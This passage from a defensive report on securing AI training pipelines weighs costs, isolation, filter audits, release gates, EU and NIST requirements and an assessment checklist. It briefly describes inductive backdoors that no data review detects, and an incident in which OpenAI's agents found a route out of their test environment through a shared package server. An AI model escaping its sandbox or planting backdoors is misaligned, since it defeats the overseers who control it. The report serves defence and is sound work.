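| Replay of ten pretraining segments | 9 days of the cluster | $1.8 million |
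| Protected hardware, at 13% overhead | 12 days of the cluster | $2.4 million |

The last two items would raise the run's computing bill by 23%, while storage and staff time would add little. These figures exclude the security team's salaries and the commercial cost of a later release. Based on them, a developer could reasonably start with access control and isolation, then add replay of supervised fine-tuning, which takes only hours. Protected hardware can wait until the developer has measured its overhead across many hosts.

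An intelligence service that recruits a data supplier could still defeat all of these controls. Banerjee and Aarne describe inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the malicious behaviour appears in the training data, because the model infers both by generalising from other examples. Two honest approvers could read every example and find nothing wrong. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting such data, so a frontier developer also has to monitor and restrict the finished model.

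### Fresh data and shared tools

Saving a fixed snapshot each week takes little extra storage, because each one adds only the new files. Holding data back has a bigger drawback, because the model trains on older data. With a week's hold, the newest hiring decision in the training data is seven days old when a model launches and 14 days old when the next model replaces it. The company can estimate the loss of accuracy by retraining last year's models without the final week of data and comparing how well the two versions predict the following week. If accuracy falls too far, it can hold back only the decisions from new accounts and accounts whose behaviour has suddenly changed.

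Isolation conflicts with shared tools, which are cheaper to run and let engineers use one login everywhere. OpenAI's agents had a route out of their test environment through a shared package server, and taking that server offline halted the company's cyber tests for two days.

Running separate copies in each zone avoids this, but someone has to patch every copy. A reasonable compromise is to share tools that only deliver files, if the receiving machine checks each file's hash, and to give each zone its own copy of any tool that holds credentials or runs commands. The shared tools still need network limits, since OpenAI's server was also a tool that only supplied packages.

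### Secret filters and outside auditors

An outside audit is most useful if the auditor can read the filter code, but each additional reader gives an attacker another person to target. In the example pipeline, adding three auditors to the nine people who can read the filters would raise the yearly risk of exposure from 4.4% to 5.8%, if the auditors' accounts are as secure as the staff's.

The developer can reduce the added risk by letting auditors read the code only on its own machines. Auditors can also test the filters without seeing the code. They write bad records, the developer runs these through the filters, and the auditors receive the share caught for each source. Before the test, the developer should give the auditors a hash of the filter code, which they can compare with the hash in the training records to confirm that the developer used the same filters on the real data.

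This arrangement shows whether the filters catch the auditors' examples, but outside researchers might try a wider variety of attacks if the code were public. A developer that keeps its filters secret should change auditors from time to time.

### One gate or several

A central promotion gate is easy to inspect, but all releases stop when it fails, and an attacker who controls it can approve anything. Adding gates can help with both problems, depending on how many must approve a release. The table assumes that each gate is down 0.5% of the time and that outages are independent.

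| Arrangement | Outage per year | Gates an attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 44 hours | One |
| Two gates, both must approve | 87 hours | Two |
| Two gates, either can approve | 13 minutes | One |
| Three gates, two must approve | 39 minutes | Two |

Three gates give the best balance, but only if they have different administrators and don't share a login system. Even then, one flaw could defeat all three if they run the same software. A small team would do better with one gate that blocks releases when the gate fails, because a few hours' delay rarely matters for a small team.

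### Strict gates and too many exceptions

If researchers request 200 outside files a month and 80% are unsigned, a gate that quarantines every unsigned file creates 160 reviews. At half an hour each, the reviews take 80 hours, or half of one person's working month. A reviewer who has approved 100 harmless files in a row will probably look less closely at the next one.

The developer can vary the rule by destination. An unsigned file in a safe format can go straight to an isolated experiment, where it can't affect a release. If only ten of the 200 files are candidates for a released model, the gate quarantines about eight, and the reviews take four hours. Tan and colleagues plan to study policies like this, which depend on how critical an artifact is.

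### Whether heavy controls slow research and get bypassed

Banerjee and Aarne warn that heavy controls reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. They give no measurements of either effect, and Tan and colleagues have not yet reported any for their gate.

There is some evidence that security slows work and that people avoid inconvenient checks. OpenAI has said that its tighter controls slowed research. Separately, most of the popular download scripts for web datasets didn't check the data against published hashes. But people who download public datasets are free to skip that check, so their behaviour doesn't show how often employees would bypass a check their company enforces.

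Supporters of stronger controls reply that secure defaults and separate tracks for experiments and releases can limit the burden. A secure default is a protection that stays on unless someone deliberately turns it off. For example, Kaggle's software automatically signs a model during upload. Automatic checks also tend to add little overhead, as Atlas and the hashing of shards during training suggest.

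Human approval takes more time. If nine post-training researchers each run four experiments a day, and each experiment needs two 15-minute approvals, each of the four approvers spends 4.5 hours a day on them. If only one experiment in 20 leads towards a release, approving just those takes each approver about 14 minutes a day. The developer must then repeat the chosen experiments from approved data and code, because releasing the experimental weights directly would bypass the approvals. The repeats add about 5% to the computing bill if they take as long as the originals.

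Separate tracks do not justify weak isolation for experiments. The incidents at OpenAI and ByteDance both began in test or research work. Experiments also influence releases: an intruder who falsifies a comparison of two vendors' datasets could lead researchers to choose the poisoned one, which would then pass through the release track as usual.

The evidence therefore supports the objection to manually approving every change, but gives little reason to avoid automatic checks. The case for separate tracks is based mainly on calculations like this one, so a developer should test it by recording how long staff wait, how many exceptions they request and how many jobs use unapproved data. If approvals get faster but staff use more private copies of the data, the controls are probably failing.

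### What law, standards and advice require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this includes, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). A company that builds a high-risk system on an open model therefore has to consider attacks on that model as well as on its own data.

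According to the non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. The passage doesn't prescribe hashes, two approvals or any other specific control.

The EU has postponed these duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the date is 2 August 2028. Both dates apply even if the supporting technical standards are late.

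The company that ranks job applicants will probably have to comply from December 2027. If its system is already on the market by then, the duties will apply only after a significant design change. It is unclear from Legal 500's summary whether new weights every week could count as such a change. The small team's email assistant is probably not high-risk. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including technical documentation and a public summary of their training content.

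A standard can make the law more specific. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that AI Act standards will create a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal publishes them. A provider that follows one can then cite it as evidence of compliance with the duties it covers.

ETSI's baseline is a European standard that builders can adopt voluntarily or write into contracts. It would not create that presumption unless the Official Journal listed it for the AI Act. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations:

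| Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of assets and their dependencies | Record the address and collection time of each scraped page |
| Separate development environments and apply least privilege | Make sure that staff can restore a known good state |
| Document where public training data came from and how the model uses it | Log changes to system prompts and other settings |
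| Publish hashes of model components supplied to others | Use independent security testers |
| Create and test a recovery plan | Analyse logs for signs of data poisoning |

The baseline does not require locked storage, verification of the training run, or two approvals for dataset changes. A developer could probably meet it and still allow one engineer to alter an approved dataset.

NIST's documents are advisory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST AI 100-2, classifies attacks on machine learning, including data poisoning, and describes possible defences. An assessor can use it for consistent terms, but a taxonomy contains no requirements to certify against. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December.

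NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and proposes priorities for each part. The comment period on the preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) ended on 30 January 2026, and in mid-November the project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile*, after an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

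The profile is not binding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use it as a benchmark for reasonable care. Until NIST finishes it, a builder should treat the draft as a source of ideas and not claim to comply with it. The data-security guidance from NSA, CISA and their partners is also not binding.

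### An assessment on one page

An assessor should choose the files, models and dates to examine, because a builder that chooses its own examples can prepare them in advance. A small team can answer "not applicable" to some of these questions if it gives a reason.

| Question | Acceptable evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change data, code, settings or weights? | A current list from the permission settings, including programs and AI agents | An organisation chart, or accounts that several people share |
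| Where did this file come from? | Its source, arrival time, collector and original hash | Only a vendor's name or a web address |
| Can one person change an approved dataset? | A refused attempt that the assessor watches | An administrator who can reset approvers' passwords alone |
| Does the job check the data it trains on? | A test job that rejects a file altered after the job started | A single check before training, or hashes stored only beside the data |
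| Can an attacker move between zones? | Failed connection attempts from inside each zone | Permanent exceptions, or one credential that works everywhere |
| Do the filters still work? | Recent results for planted records, separately for each source | A filter team that writes and marks its own tests |
| What must a model have before release? | A written list of required records, and a test file that the gate blocked | Staff who can override the gate alone |
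| Which data produced this model? | A complete trace, including the base model and any synthetic data | Missing steps, or models recorded only by name |
| Did the training run follow the approved plan? | A replay on separately built software, or a stated reason for not doing one | A normal-looking training curve as the only evidence |
| Can staff restore a clean version? | A timed restoration of old data and a working model | Backups that nobody has tried to use |
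| Do staff work around the controls? | Waiting times, exceptions with expiry dates, and a search for private copies | No records, or a growing list of old exceptions |
| Which attack could still succeed? | A specific answer, with limits on the released model to reduce the harm | A claim that signed data must be safe |
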